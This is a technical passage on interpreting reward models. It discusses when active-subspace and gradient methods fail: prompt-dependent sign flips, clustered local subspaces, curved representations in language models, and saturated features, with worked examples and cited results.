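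Take only two objectives, helpfulness and safety, with perpendicular heads of length one. Suppose half of the prompts are everyday requests with weights 0.9 and 0.1, and half are dangerous requests with weights 0.1 and 0.9. Then

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0.41 & 0.09 \\ 0.09 & 0.41 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalue 0.50 along $(1,1)$ and 0.32 along $(1,-1)$. The top eigenvector is an equal blend of helpfulness and safety, about 39 degrees away from the direction that the model uses on either kind of prompt. The plain average of the 19 heads that Nadaf used has the same weakness.

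A gate with non-negative weights can switch an objective off but can't turn it into a penalty. A sign flip has to come from two heads that point in roughly opposite directions or from the layers below them. The lower layers can cause a flip in any reward model, because the final hidden state already mixes the prompt with the response. Christian and colleagues illustrate the reversal of sentiment with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2. That model has a single fixed head, so an analyst has to take gradients at an earlier layer to see the change.

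### Directions that change during a conversation

A reward model's prompt can be a whole conversation, and the earlier turns may change how the network represents the last one. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this in language models, mainly the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and not in reward models.

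They looked for a direction that represents whether an answer is factual.

1. Write yes/no questions on basic science and on the model's identity, balanced so that "yes" and "no" are each correct equally often.
2. Run the model on each question with each answer, and store the hidden state at the answer token.
3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts from the hidden state whether the answer is factual. Its weights give the direction.
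4. Place a conversation before the questions, and measure whether factual answers still lie further along the direction than non-factual ones.

Lampinen and colleagues first told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two questions with wrong answers. Factual and non-factual answers then swapped sides along the factuality direction, and a direction for ethical answers reversed in the same way. One explanation is that the regression had found something like "the answer that is expected here", which normally coincides with the truth. They therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data and fitted a factuality direction that worked in both settings.

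This sturdier direction still reversed in longer conversations, but only for questions on the topic of the conversation. In one conversation, the model discussed its own consciousness, and in another it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. By the end, the false answers to questions on these topics lay on the factual side, while the answers to general science questions stayed roughly where they were. The results were similar whether Gemma had written the replies or the researchers had pasted in a script. When a script had two models argue for and against being conscious, the representation switched back and forth with the side the model was playing.

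The effect was much weaker after a science-fiction story that the conversation presented as fiction. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4-billion one. Lampinen and colleagues reproduced the opposite-day result on Qwen3 14B, but that model didn't answer the harder questions reliably enough for the other tests. The researchers used few conversations, and because they measured the hidden state after the answer, they could not easily check whether these representations cause the model's behaviour.

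In a reward model, a reversal like this could change what a direction at a hidden layer means without changing the subspace the score depends on. Suppose the score depends on a hidden layer only through a fixed direction $\mathbf{d}$, and the conversation moves false answers to the high end of $\mathbf{d}$. The score is still a ridge function of that layer, and the active-subspace method would still recover $\mathbf{d}$. But the label "factuality" would be wrong in that conversation, because false answers would now score higher. The gradients at the token embeddings would also change, because the same wording would raise the score in one conversation and lower it in another.

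### A separate subspace for each group of inputs

Engineers have the same difficulty with simulators whose behavior changes with operating conditions. *Clustered active-subspace based local Gaussian Process emulator* (Xiong, Cai and Li, 2021) divides the inputs into clusters and computes a subspace for each one.

1. Sample inputs and compute the output and its gradient at each.
2. Measure the distance between two inputs as $1 - |\cos\theta|$, where $\theta$ is the angle between their gradients. Optionally, mix in some of the ordinary distance between the inputs.
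3. Join the closest inputs into clusters, and join clusters step by step until the chosen number remains.
4. Compute a gradient matrix in each cluster and keep its leading eigenvectors.
5. Train a classifier that assigns a new input to a cluster without knowing its gradient.
6. In each cluster, fit a regression on the kept coordinates.

The method was tested on two mathematical functions and a differential equation, with 1,000 training inputs each. The table gives the squared prediction error as a share of the total squared output when each subspace has two directions and the clustering only uses gradients.

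| Test | Inputs | One global subspace | 2 clusters | 3 clusters | 4 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function with four separate regions | 50 | 86.1% | 72.1% | 57.6% | 20.3% |
| Mixture of three smooth peaks | 50 | 37.6% | 25.2% | 23.6% | 36.6% |
| Differential equation with four regions | 100 | 41.0% | 27.8% | 27.9% | 20.1% |

The function with four regions is similar to the fifty-direction example. The signs of $x_1$ and $x_2$ determine which of four formulas applies, and the formulas use seven directions among the other coordinates. The global method found all seven, but its error with seven directions was 81.7%, worse than the 67.5% from a regression on all fifty inputs. This is probably because the function jumps at the borders between regions and is flat in $x_1$ and $x_2$ everywhere else. The gradient matrix therefore gives these two coordinates no weight, even though they determine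 which formula applies.

The error depends heavily on the number of clusters. With the three smooth peaks, adding a fourth cluster removed nearly all of the gain over the global subspace, and with only one direction per cluster it made the error larger than the global one. Xiong and colleagues choose the number by cross-validation, fitting on part of the data and measuring the error on the rest. For the differential equation, the cross-validated error was 30.3% with four clusters and 30.2% with five, and they chose four, the simpler option. Clustering did not help in a variant of that problem, where the lowest error was 12.57% with clusters and 12.44% with a single global subspace.

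Their distance would fail on the sign-flip example. The absolute value makes $\mathbf{w}$ and $-\mathbf{w}$ identical, so all the gradients are at distance zero and the two kinds of prompt can't be separated. Using $1-\cos\theta$ as the distance would put the two kinds at distance 2, but it would also unnecessarily split a function such as $(\mathbf{w}^T\mathbf{x})^2$, whose slope changes sign along a single direction, into two clusters. For a reward model, it may be safer to group the prompts first, for instance by topic or task, and then compute the gradients within each group.

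Romor, Tezzele and Rozza (2022), in *A local approach to parameter space reduction for regression and classification tasks*, start from the global gradient matrix instead. They measure the distance between inputs along its eigenvectors, giving more weight to those with large eigenvalues, and cluster the inputs around representative samples. They then compute a local subspace in each cluster and can keep splitting clusters as long as the fit on held-out data improves. In the sign-flip example, with gradients taken only with respect to the response, this distance would depend only on $\mathbf{w}^T\mathbf{x}$. The clusters would therefore group responses by formality, and each would mix the two kinds of prompt.

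They also prove that using more clusters can make the approximation worse. In their counterexample, the function rises steadily along $x_1$ except in a narrow strip, where it has tiny but very rapid ripples along $x_2$. Because the ripples are steep, the local subspace for the strip keeps $x_2$ and drops $x_1$, whereas the global subspace keeps $x_1$ and does slightly better. The gradient-based error bound never increases when one splits a cluster and keeps the same number of directions, so an analyst can detect this problem from the held-out error but not from the bound.

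Each split also leaves less data per cluster, so Romor and colleagues set a minimum cluster size. If 1,000 gradients are divided evenly among fifty prompt types, each type has 20, and its local subspace can have at most 20 directions. Kundu and Wycoff prove that sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the error in each local matrix is about seven times as large as with all 1,000 gradients. Clustering also takes time, and the time needed to choose representative samples grows roughly with the cube of the number of samples. For a reward model, it is important to hold out whole prompts when choosing the number of clusters. If responses to the same prompt appear in both the fitting data and the test data, very small clusters could look better than they are.

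### How far local subspaces lie from the global one

It is also possible to measure how much the subspace varies before deciding whether to split the inputs. Zou and Lewis (2025), in *Overcoming global sensitivity limitations*, compare a local subspace with the global one by the distance

$$\big\|W W^T - \widetilde{W}\widetilde{W}^T\big\|,$$

where the columns of $W$ are the leading eigenvectors of the global gradient matrix and those of $\widetilde{W}$ are the leading eigenvectors of the local one. The product $WW^T$ is the matrix that projects a vector onto the subspace, so it doesn't depend on which eigenvectors one uses to describe the subspace. For two single directions, with the usual matrix norm, the distance is the sine of the angle between them. It is zero for $\mathbf{w}$ and $-\mathbf{w}$, so this measure doesn't detect a sign flip either. Romor and colleagues use a similar distance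 in a second method, which groups inputs directly by their local subspaces.

Zou and Lewis applied the measure to a six-parameter model of two competing types of tumour cell. They divided each parameter's range into eight intervals, giving 262,144 regions, and sampled ten points in each region. They also used the eigenvalues and eigenvectors to rank the parameters by importance, both globally and in every region. The global ranking occurred in only 1,526 regions (0.6%), making it the 53rd most common local ranking. The growth rate of the first cell type ranked first globally but last in five of the ten most common local rankings.

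The growth rate ranked high because of a small part of the parameter space, where growth is slow and the output is very sensitive to the growth rate. A reward model could show the same effect. Suppose a tenth of the prompts have a slope of 10 along one direction, and the rest have a slope of 1 along a perpendicular one. The eigenvalues are $0.1 \times 100 = 10$ and $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. The top direction is irrelevant to nine prompts in ten, even though the gap between the eigenvalues looks convincing.

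In a region near the centre of the parameter range, a regression on one local direction, with three fitted coefficients, was more accurate than a regression on five global directions, with 56. In the corner where all six parameters are small, two local directions did about as well as three global ones. So the benefit of using local directions varies by region.

The method needed about 2.6 million gradients to estimate the local subspaces of a model with six inputs. A grid with eight intervals per coordinate is infeasible for a hidden state with 4,096 coordinates, and ten gradients per region would be too few to estimate a subspace reliably in that many dimensions. With a reward model, the analyst would have to compare the subspaces of groups of prompts instead of grid regions.

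### A fixed direction with variable strength

If only the strength or the sign of a direction depends on the prompt, there is no need for separate subspaces. One can keep the direction and let the prompt set a coefficient. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, do this for steering language models with concept vectors. Ordinary steering adds the same multiple of the vector everywhere. Their method replaces the hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ with

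$$\mathbf{h} + (\mathbf{c}^T\mathbf{h} + c_0)\,\mathbf{d},$$

where $\mathbf{d}$ is a fixed concept vector for the layer, and $\mathbf{c}$ and $c_0$ are learned. The coefficient in brackets can be large, small or negative depending on the context.

The method first extracts $\mathbf{d}$ from up to 200 labelled prompts per task, for example with the gradient-matrix method of Beaglehole and colleagues. It then freezes the language model and trains only $\mathbf{c}$ and $c_0$ at each layer, so that the steered model predicts ten example completions well. Because the coefficient can change sign, steering can make one field more positive and another more negative within the same text. As in the sign-flip example, there is a single direction whose sign depends on the context.

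With the same vectors, using a variable strength instead of a fixed one raised average accuracy across 11 tasks from 65.1% to 86.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 74.4% to 88.0% for Llama-3.1-70B, from 73.8% to 83.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 51.3% to 58.9% for Llama-3.2-1B. Variable strength was also faster to tune. Tuning it took 218 seconds on average for the 70-billion-parameter model, while searching for the best fixed strength took 10,604 seconds because the search has to generate and grade text for every candidate value.

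The gains came mostly from the more complex tasks. Step-by-step reasoning in mathematics improved by 34 percentage points and translation by about 22. Shifting to positive sentiment improved by 1.5 points, while refusing unsafe requests fell by 0.5 and writing in an overblown style fell by almost 5. A constant strength is therefore already enough for some properties. An earlier method that also adapts to the context, but only by using a gate to decide when to apply one shared strength, did about as well as fixed steering.

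Success with a variable coefficient is weak evidence that the direction is the right one. Hsu and colleagues repeated the experiment with random directions, and on Qwen2.5-7B these reached 72.4% with a variable coefficient, compared with 86.5% for the concept vectors. The concept vectors reached only 65.1% at a fixed strength, so the learned coefficient apparently accounts for much of the success. These experiments were on language models, but the same caution applies to describing a reward model as a fixed direction times a coefficient that depends on the prompt. If the coefficient is flexible enough, many directions will fit, and the analyst would have to show that the chosen one fits clearly better than random ones.

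## What if reward follows a curve instead of a straight direction?

The score can have curved level sets, where a level set is the set of all inputs that receive the same score. The hidden states can also lie on a curved set, such as a circle, regardless of how the score depends on them. Curved data alone need not cause trouble for a linear method, though people often confuse the two cases.

Suppose a hidden state encodes the month a response is about as a point on a circle, $\mathbf{h} = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, and the score is $\mathbf{w}^T\mathbf{h}$ with $\mathbf{w} = (1, 0)$. The score rises and falls like a cosine over the year, but it is linear in the hidden state. Its level sets are straight lines, and its gradient is $\mathbf{w}$ for every text, so the gradient matrix has a single non-zero eigenvalue. One direction therefore describes the score exactly, even though the hidden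 states lie on a circle.

### One number that needs every direction

The squared length $f(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x}\|^2$ is the opposite case. Its level sets are spheres, so one number, the distance from the origin, determines the score. But for standard normal inputs with $d$ coordinates, the gradient matrix is $4I$, as in the earlier example of layers that square each coordinate. All directions therefore rank equally, and the method gives no reason to drop any of them. If the analyst keeps only $k$ coordinates anyway, the best prediction is the sum of their squares plus $d-k$, the average contribution of the rest. Each squared coordinate has variance 2, so the prediction explains $2k/2d = k/d$ of the total variance. With 4,096 coordinates, 40 directions explain less than 1%.

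A reward model could behave like this if it gave the highest score to one ideal response and took off points for every kind of departure from it, $r = -\|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{m}\|^2$. How bad this is for a linear method depends on how far the sampled responses are from the ideal $\mathbf{m}$, because a large sphere looks almost flat from close up. Suppose the responses are again normally distributed with unit variance, but their centre is a distance $L$ from $\mathbf{m}$. The gradient matrix then has the eigenvalue $4(1+L^2)$ along the line from the centre to $\mathbf{m}$ and 4 along every other direction. The single top direction explains a share of

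$$\frac{2+4L^2}{2d+4L^2}$$

of the variance. For $d = 4{,}096$ and $L = 64$, which is also the typical distance of a response from the centre, this is two thirds. The top eigenvalue is 16,388, more than four thousand times the next one. An analyst would see an enormous spectral gap, keep one direction, and lose a third of the variance, because the 4,095 small eigenvalues add up to 16,380.

### A reward that peaks at one angle

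Return to the circle, with every angle equally common, and let the reward peak at one angle. Write $\varphi$ for the angle between a hidden state and the peak, and let

$$r = \Big(\frac{1+\cos\varphi}{2}\Big)^8.$$

The score is 1 at the peak, falls to one half about 33 degrees away, and is close to zero over the far half of the circle. The table shows how much of the score's variance the analyst can explain with one or two linear coordinates.

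| Coordinates kept | Best straight-line fit | Best fit of any shape |
|---|---|---|
| Along the peak | 60% | 100% |
| At right angles to the peak | 0% | 31% |
| Both | 60% | 100% |

The score is a function of $\cos\varphi$, which is the coordinate along the peak, so one direction is enough if $g$ can be nonlinear. This works because the score is symmetric around its peak. A reward model that favours gift ideas in the weeks before Christmas but not in the weeks after would give different scores to two angles with the same $\cos\varphi$, and one coordinate along the peak could only predict their average. Two coordinates always work, since together they determine the angle.

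Finding the better of the two directions from gradients is harder, because two networks can give the same scores everywhere on the circle and still have different gradients. One network could compute the score from $\mathbf{w}^T\mathbf{h}$, where $\mathbf{w}$ points at the peak. Its gradients all lie along $\mathbf{w}$, so the method finds the right direction. Another network could first divide $\mathbf{h}$ by its length, as the final normalisation in a language model does. Its gradients are at right angles to the hidden state. The score changes fastest close to the peak, where these gradients are also nearly at right angles to $\mathbf{w}$, so 70% of the total steepness falls on the direction perpendicular to $\mathbf{w}$. An analyst who kept only the top eigenvector for this second network would explain 31% of the variance, although the discarded direction, $\mathbf{w}$, explains all of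 it.

A narrower peak makes this worse. With an exponent of 50 instead of 8, the score falls to one half at about 13 degrees. The perpendicular direction then has 94% of the steepness, which looks like a convincing spectral gap, but explains only 44% of the variance.

### Curved features in language models

In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues found the best-known circles in a real network, which are arrangements of the days of the week and the months of the year in the language model Mistral 7B. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) looked at the same hidden states in three dimensions instead of two and found that the loops also rise and fall in the third dimension, so they look like circles only from above.

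Modell and colleagues then fed short phrases about colours and dates to an OpenAI text-embedding model, which turns a text into a vector with 3,072 coordinates, and used PCA to reduce the vectors to three dimensions. Each set forms a loop, with the colours in the order of the colour wheel. For the years from 1900 to 1999, they used hidden states from layer 7 of GPT2-small, after a sparse autoencoder had isolated the part related to years. These lie along a winding curve. To check the order of the years, they linked each point to its ten nearest neighbours and measured the distance from 1900 along the links. The rank correlation between these distances and the true order was above 0.99.

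Distances along the curve also carry information. Recent years are further apart than early ones, and the spacing matches the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, with a correlation of 0.99. Modell and colleagues chose this scale after an ordinary timeline had failed to fit, so the high correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. A plain yearly cycle gave a correlation of 0.97 for dates, and the match for colours was weaker. With the text embeddings, distances matched a simple loop only after PCA had removed most of the dimensions, and the removed dimensions often had clear structure too.

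*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, shows what a network does with such a curve. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model receives only tokens, so it has to compute how many characters the current line already has.

1. They took ordinary prose, removed the line breaks, and put new ones in at widths from 15 to 150 characters.
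2. For each character count from 1 to 150, they averaged the hidden states after layer 2.
3. They applied PCA to the 150 averages. Six components captured 95% of the variance, and within these six dimensions the averages form a twisting curve that resembles a helix.
4. They removed this subspace from the hidden states of an early layer. The model's predictions became much worse when the next token was a line break and changed little otherwise.
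5. In one prompt, they replaced the average for the true count, 42 characters, with the average for another count. Doing this within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

A linear probe also predicts the character count from the hidden state with an $R^2$ of 0.985, even though the model stores the count along a curve. A high $R^2$ therefore doesn't show that the model uses one straight direction. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a single direction wouldn't let the model tell neighbouring counts apart well enough, while a separate dimension for each of the 150 counts would be wasteful. A curve that ripples through a few dimensions is a compromise between the two.

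Two other papers report similar shapes. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) moved hidden states smoothly between the averages for neighbouring values of a concept. On tasks such as naming a colour from its code or describing a temperature, the model's answers also changed smoothly, which suggests the model uses the curve. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found curved surfaces that encode a model's estimates of the centre and spread of a series of numbers. The surface for both quantities together was not the sum of the curves for each one.

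All of these features are quantities or cycles whose order is known in advance, partly because the methods require this. Modell and colleagues have to guess the shape before they can test it, and they expect this to be difficult for features such as emotions. Gurnee and colleagues make a similar point about complex concepts. So it is hard to say whether tact or helpfulness would also follow a curve.

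### The evidence from reward models

We know of no study that has tested a reward model's hidden states for curved features. Developers build reward models from language models, so the curves for dates and counts are probably present when training starts. Nobody seems to have checked whether they remain after training or whether the score depends on them. Published work on reward models' representations tends to use linear tools such as the PCA in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, which would show a circle as two separate components.

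The closest evidence concerns response length. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B, then fitted a small network to predict the score from the number of tokens alone. The fitted score rises almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then flattens and in some cases dips slightly.

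They used the fitted curve to train the length preference out of the model. The original Qwen model agreed with human annotators on 80.7% of pairs where the annotators preferred the longer response, but on only 56.9% where they preferred the shorter one. Training against the curve reduced this gap from 24 points to 8, while two methods that assume a linear relation left gaps of 19 and 21 points. Overall accuracy barely changed. The methods differ in other ways too, so the shape of the curve may not be the only reason for the improvement.

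This bend is consistent with the ridge assumption, because length is a single variable and $g$ can have any shape. The bend also may not come from length. Zhao and colleagues fitted the curve to responses to many different prompts, and the loss doesn't fix the score level of one prompt relative to another. If prompts that tend to get long answers have lower score levels, the curve would flatten even if added length raised the reward model's score by the same amount at every point.

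*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies a model that must infer a person's reward function from a set of their comparisons. The paper proves that as the parameters of the reward function vary, the information in the comparisons traces out a curved set, and no fixed linear map can recover the parameters everywhere. Extra signals about how strongly the person prefers a response can help. The theorem limits what a linear method can learn about a person, but doesn't describe how a trained reward model stores features.

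### Following the gradient uphill

If the level sets are curved, an analyst can replace the straight direction with a curve that follows the gradient, as *Active Manifolds* (Bridges, Gruber and colleagues, 2019) does.

1. Sample inputs, and compute the score and its gradient at each.
2. From a starting point, take small steps in the direction of the gradient at the nearest sample, until the path leaves the region or loops back on itself. Then do the same downhill. The joined path is the active manifold, and the score increases all the way along it.
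3. Fit a smooth, increasing function to the scores along the path.
4. To predict the score of a new input, move from it at right angles to the gradient, toward the path. The score stays nearly constant on the way, so its value where the walk meets the path is the prediction.

For $\|\mathbf{x}\|^2$, the path is a ray from the origin. Every other point can be moved onto the ray along a sphere centered at the origin, so one path replaces all 4,096 directions.

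Bridges and colleagues compared the method with active subspaces on three functions of two variables, with both variables between -1 and 1. The table gives the average absolute error on held-out points.

| Function | Active manifold | Active subspace | Points the walk could predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e^{y-x^2}$ | 0.007 | 0.585 | 86.7% |
| $x^2+y^2$ | 0.016 | 0.395 | 77.0% |
| $x^3+y^3+0.2x+0.6y$ | 0.011 | 0.982 | 92.9% |

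The comparison is too favourable to the new method. For $x^2+y^2$, predicting the mean of 2/3 everywhere would give an error of 0.35, and the best fit using a single coordinate would give about 0.26. The active-subspace fit did worse than both, so something other than the choice of direction must have gone wrong. The new method's error of 0.016 is still far below 0.26.

The active-manifold errors also leave out the points for which the walk failed. For $x^2+y^2$, the walk fails in any corner of the square where the path does not end, because the circles through that corner leave the square before they meet the path. The largest circle that fits in the square covers 78.5% of it, close to the 77% of points for which the walk succeeded.

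Errors were about four times lower than with active subspaces on a five-input physical model of a conducting fluid flowing between two plates. The path also showed how each input's influence changes from low to high output. For the induced magnetic field, the applied pressure mattered less than two other inputs along most of the path, but more than either in the last quarter. An average over the whole region would hide this change. For a reward model, a similar plot might show that one property separates bad responses from mediocre ones and another separates good responses from excellent ones.

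The method has serious limits, several of which Bridges and colleagues discuss. The path can get stuck at a critical point, where the gradient is zero, and they have no effective fix yet. Level sets can also come in separate pieces. If a reward model gives high scores to a short, direct answer and to a long, careful one but low scores to anything in between, a path up one peak never meets the level sets around the other, and the analyst needs a second path. The method was also about ten times slower than active subspaces in two dimensions, and the difference grew with more dimensions. In a reward model, each step along the path would take a forward and a backward pass if no sampled gradient is close enough, whereas running the model gives the score in one forward pass. The path would also go through hidden states that no text produces.

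An analyst who finds such a path also learns little about how simple the model is. Away from critical points, every smooth score has one, and a single curved coordinate is enough because the score itself can serve as that coordinate. A nonlinear reduction is informative only if the curved coordinate is simpler than the score.

### Learning curved coordinates

Another approach is to bend the whole space until the level sets become flat. Zhang, Zhang and Hinkle (2019) do this in *Learning nonlinear level sets for dimensionality reduction in function approximation* by training an invertible network that maps the inputs $\mathbf{x}$ to new coordinates $\mathbf{z}$.

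1. Sample inputs with their scores and gradients.
2. Split the coordinates into two halves. Each layer updates one half using the other and then the reverse, so every step can be undone exactly.
3. For each new coordinate $z_i$, compute the direction in which $\mathbf{x}$ moves when $z_i$ changes.
4. Choose which coordinates should be inactive, and train the network to make their directions perpendicular to the gradient. Changing an inactive coordinate then moves the input along a level set and leaves the score the same.
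5. Add a penalty that keeps the map from squashing the space, and finally fit a regression from $\mathbf{z}$ to the score.

They tested this on $\sin(\|\mathbf{x}\|^2)$ with 20 inputs, each between 0 and 1. The table gives the relative error of the larger of two regression networks on new data.

| Training samples | No transformation | Active subspace | Nonlinear level sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96.7% | 95.4% | 98.2% |
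| 500 | 61.2% | 66.0% | 13.4% |
| 10,000 | 9.2% | 2.4% | 1.8% |

Every method fails with 100 samples. The gain is large at 500 samples and small at 10,000. A smaller regression network with ten hidden units still gained a lot at 10,000 samples, with an error of 3.1% against 29.6% for active subspaces. On a rocket shell design problem with eight inputs, the error at 500 samples was 12.0% against 47.3% for active subspaces.

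These results come more from reshaping the inputs than from reducing their number. *Nonlinear Level Set Learning for Function Approximation on Sparse Data* (2021) points out that the original method still gives the regression all the transformed coordinates. The active-subspace regression must also have received nearly all 20, since an error of 2.4% would otherwise be impossible.

The test function is also less curved than it seems. Its inputs lie between 0 and 1, so the samples are all to one side of the origin, and the sum of the inputs explains 15/16 of the variance of $\|\mathbf{x}\|^2$. By our rough calculation, a good fit using only that sum would predict the sine with an error of about 33%, half the error of active subspaces with 500 samples. The nonlinear method would still be more accurate, but by a smaller margin.

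Placing the origin at a corner also avoids a problem that training can't fix. Suppose a score has a single highest point inside the region, and an invertible map leaves only $z_1$ active. Every input with the same $z_1$ as that point would then share the highest score, so the peak would be a surface instead of a point. The reward for closeness to an ideal response therefore can't be reduced to one coordinate this way if the ideal lies among the sampled responses.

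Zhang and colleagues also note that the method needs gradients, that the map it learns is not unique, and that the penalty in step 5 requires the determinant of a matrix with as many rows as there are inputs. For a hidden state, that means a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix for every sample. *Level set learning with pseudo-reversible neural networks for nonlinear dimension reduction* (2021) relaxes the requirement of exact invertibility and maps the inputs directly to a few active variables.

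Non-uniqueness matters most for interpretation. An analyst can compare a straight direction with a concept vector or remove it from the reward head. A learned coordinate has no fixed direction to name, because it corresponds to a different direction at every input, and another training run may produce a different coordinate that fits equally well.

A more restrained method chooses the coordinate from a fixed family of simple functions, such as polynomials of degree 2. *(Non)linear dimension reduction of input parameter space using gradient information* (Prieur, 2022) selects the polynomials whose gradients, at each input, best reproduce the gradient of the score. If the family contains only linear functions, this gives the active subspace. With degree 2, it can find $\|\mathbf{x}\|^2$ exactly. The method has an error bound like the one for active subspaces, but the bound requires a Poincaré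 inequality on every level set of the chosen coordinates, and proving this in general remains an open problem. With 4,096 input dimensions, a polynomial of degree 2 has about 8.4 million coefficients, so the method would be practical for a reward model only after some other method had reduced the number of dimensions.

### How many straight directions a curve needs

An active subspace can still capture curved features. A curve that twists through six dimensions lies inside a flat six-dimensional subspace. If the later layers read the character count only from that subspace, whatever they compute from it is a ridge function of six directions. The experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku support this, since changing the hidden state within six dimensions was enough to change the line breaks.

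The curve may even be what makes a linear readout possible. Suppose a response has formality $z$ between 0 and 1, and the hidden state has $z$ and $z^2$ as coordinates, so it follows a parabola as $z$ varies. The score $4z - 4z^2$ peaks at medium formality, but it is a linear function of the two coordinates, with the constant gradient $(4, -4)$. Modell and colleagues suggest that networks bend their representations so that each layer can compute more functions of a feature with linear operations. In their construction, $p+2$ dimensions are enough to make every polynomial of degree $p$ linear. Gurnee and colleagues found something similar at the end of the line-breaking computation. The model represents the number of characters left and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, where a linear boundary separates cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't.

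The direction the analyst recovers is then harder to interpret. In the formality example, $(4, -4)$ means something like "moderately formal", and moving a hidden state along it takes the state off the parabola. The score rises without limit in that direction, although no actual response scores above 1.

A hundred features with six dimensions each would together need 600 directions. That is far fewer than 4,096, but no one can plot a function of 600 variables, and even a quadratic $g$ would have 180,901 coefficients to fit. If each feature contributes separately to the score, a hundred functions of six variables are enough, and quadratic versions would have about 2,700 coefficients in total.

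## What happens when a feature matters but the gradient is near zero?

Some features saturate, meaning they change the score only up to a point. Suppose a reward model gives full credit for safety once a response clearly refuses a dangerous request. A slightly firmer refusal adds nothing, so the gradient along the refusal feature is zero, although deleting the refusal would lower the score a lot. The zero gradient could be mistaken for a sign that the feature is irrelevant, but it is zero because the response already has plenty of the feature.

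Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with a function of one variable:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x),$$

where $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$ is $t$ for positive $t$ and 0 otherwise. The function equals $x$ up to $x = 1$ and stays at 1 from there on. It rises from 0 to 1 between $x = 0$ and $x = 2$, but its slope at 2 is zero. Multiplying that slope by the distance from 0 gives an estimated effect of 0, when the true effect is 1. If two inputs differ in a single feature and get different outputs, Sundararajan and colleagues require an attribution method to give that feature some credit. They call this property sensitivity, and plain gradients violate it.

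An analyst can still find a saturated feature by removing it, unless another feature keeps the score unchanged. Let $a$ and $b$ stand for refusals in the first and last sentences, and let the score be $\min(1, a+b)$. At $a = b = 1$, the sum is 2, which is above the cap, so both slopes are zero. Removing either refusal leaves the score at 1, while removing both lowers it to 0.

### A perfect spectral gap for the wrong feature

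Saturation can make the active-subspace method discard the most important feature. Take

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \tanh(5x_1) + 0.1\,x_2,$$

where $x_1$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability and $x_2$ has a standard normal distribution. The hyperbolic tangent is an S-shaped curve that levels off at $-1$ and $+1$, and at both values of $x_1$ it is almost flat.

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at every sampled input | 0.0009 | 0.1 |
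| Mean squared slope | 0.0000008 | 0.01 |
| Share of the variance of the score | 99% | 1% |

The gradient is the same at every sampled input, so the gradient matrix has one eigenvalue of 0.01 and one of exactly zero. The top eigenvector lies half a degree from the $x_2$ axis. An analyst would conclude that the score is an exact ridge function of one variable and keep a direction that explains about 1% of the variance.

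The error bound gives no protection here, because no finite Poincaré constant exists when the inputs form separate clusters.

A single text in the gap between the clusters could reverse the result. The slope along $x_1$ is 5 at $x_1 = 0$, so one such text in a sample of a thousand adds $5^2/1000 = 0.025$ to the mean squared slope, which is enough to put $x_1$ ahead of $x_2$.

### Where a reward model can saturate

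Attention is one likely place to find features that matter but have near-zero gradients. An attention head compares a query vector at one position with key vectors at the others, and a softmax turns the results into weights that add up to one. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that if only one key varies, its weight is a sigmoid of the dot product between key and query. If the input to that sigmoid is 6, the weight is 0.9975 and the slope is 0.0025. Lowering the input to $-6$ cuts the weight to 0.0025, but extrapolating from the slope gives a drop of only 0.03.

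Kramár and colleagues compared gradient estimates with activation patching in language models. On one pair of prompts for Pythia-12B, the gradient estimates ranked many queries and keys far too low, often ones where patching changed the attention weights a lot. Their fix recomputes the softmax with the new query or key and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. In this example, it corrected most of these errors among attention components. Applying it to all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

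They also found near-zero estimates for components that raise the output directly but lower it through later layers. If the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is $-0.9$, the total is 0.1. Overestimating the indirect effect by 11% reduces the estimated total to about 0.001, a hundred times too small, even though nothing has saturated.

Gates can also block gradients. In Llama-style models, each MLP multiplies one set of values by a set of gates. When a gate is near zero, changes to the value it multiplies have almost no effect, but a larger change to the text could open the gate. ArmoRM's gate differs slightly because it depends only on the prompt. If it gives safety a weight of 0.001, the small slope along the safety head is correct for every response to that prompt, and misleads only an analyst who applies it to other prompts.

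Normalisation saturates when one feature dominates the hidden state. Suppose the hidden state is $(x, 1)$, normalisation rescales it to length one, and the score is the first coordinate of the result, $x/\sqrt{x^2+1}$. At $x = 10$, the score is 0.995 and its slope is about 0.001. The linear head after the normalisation has the same slope everywhere, so it doesn't saturate.

Checking only each component's own activation function can miss these problems. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured how strongly a language model's output curves as one internal value changes. In three model families, this curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the local activation function would suggest, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). Correcting gradient estimates with the local curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction. Zhang and Wang conclude that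 most of the error comes from the layers after the component. The attention fix of Kramár and colleagues still handles one specific nonlinearity exactly, but these results suggest that other errors remain after the fix.

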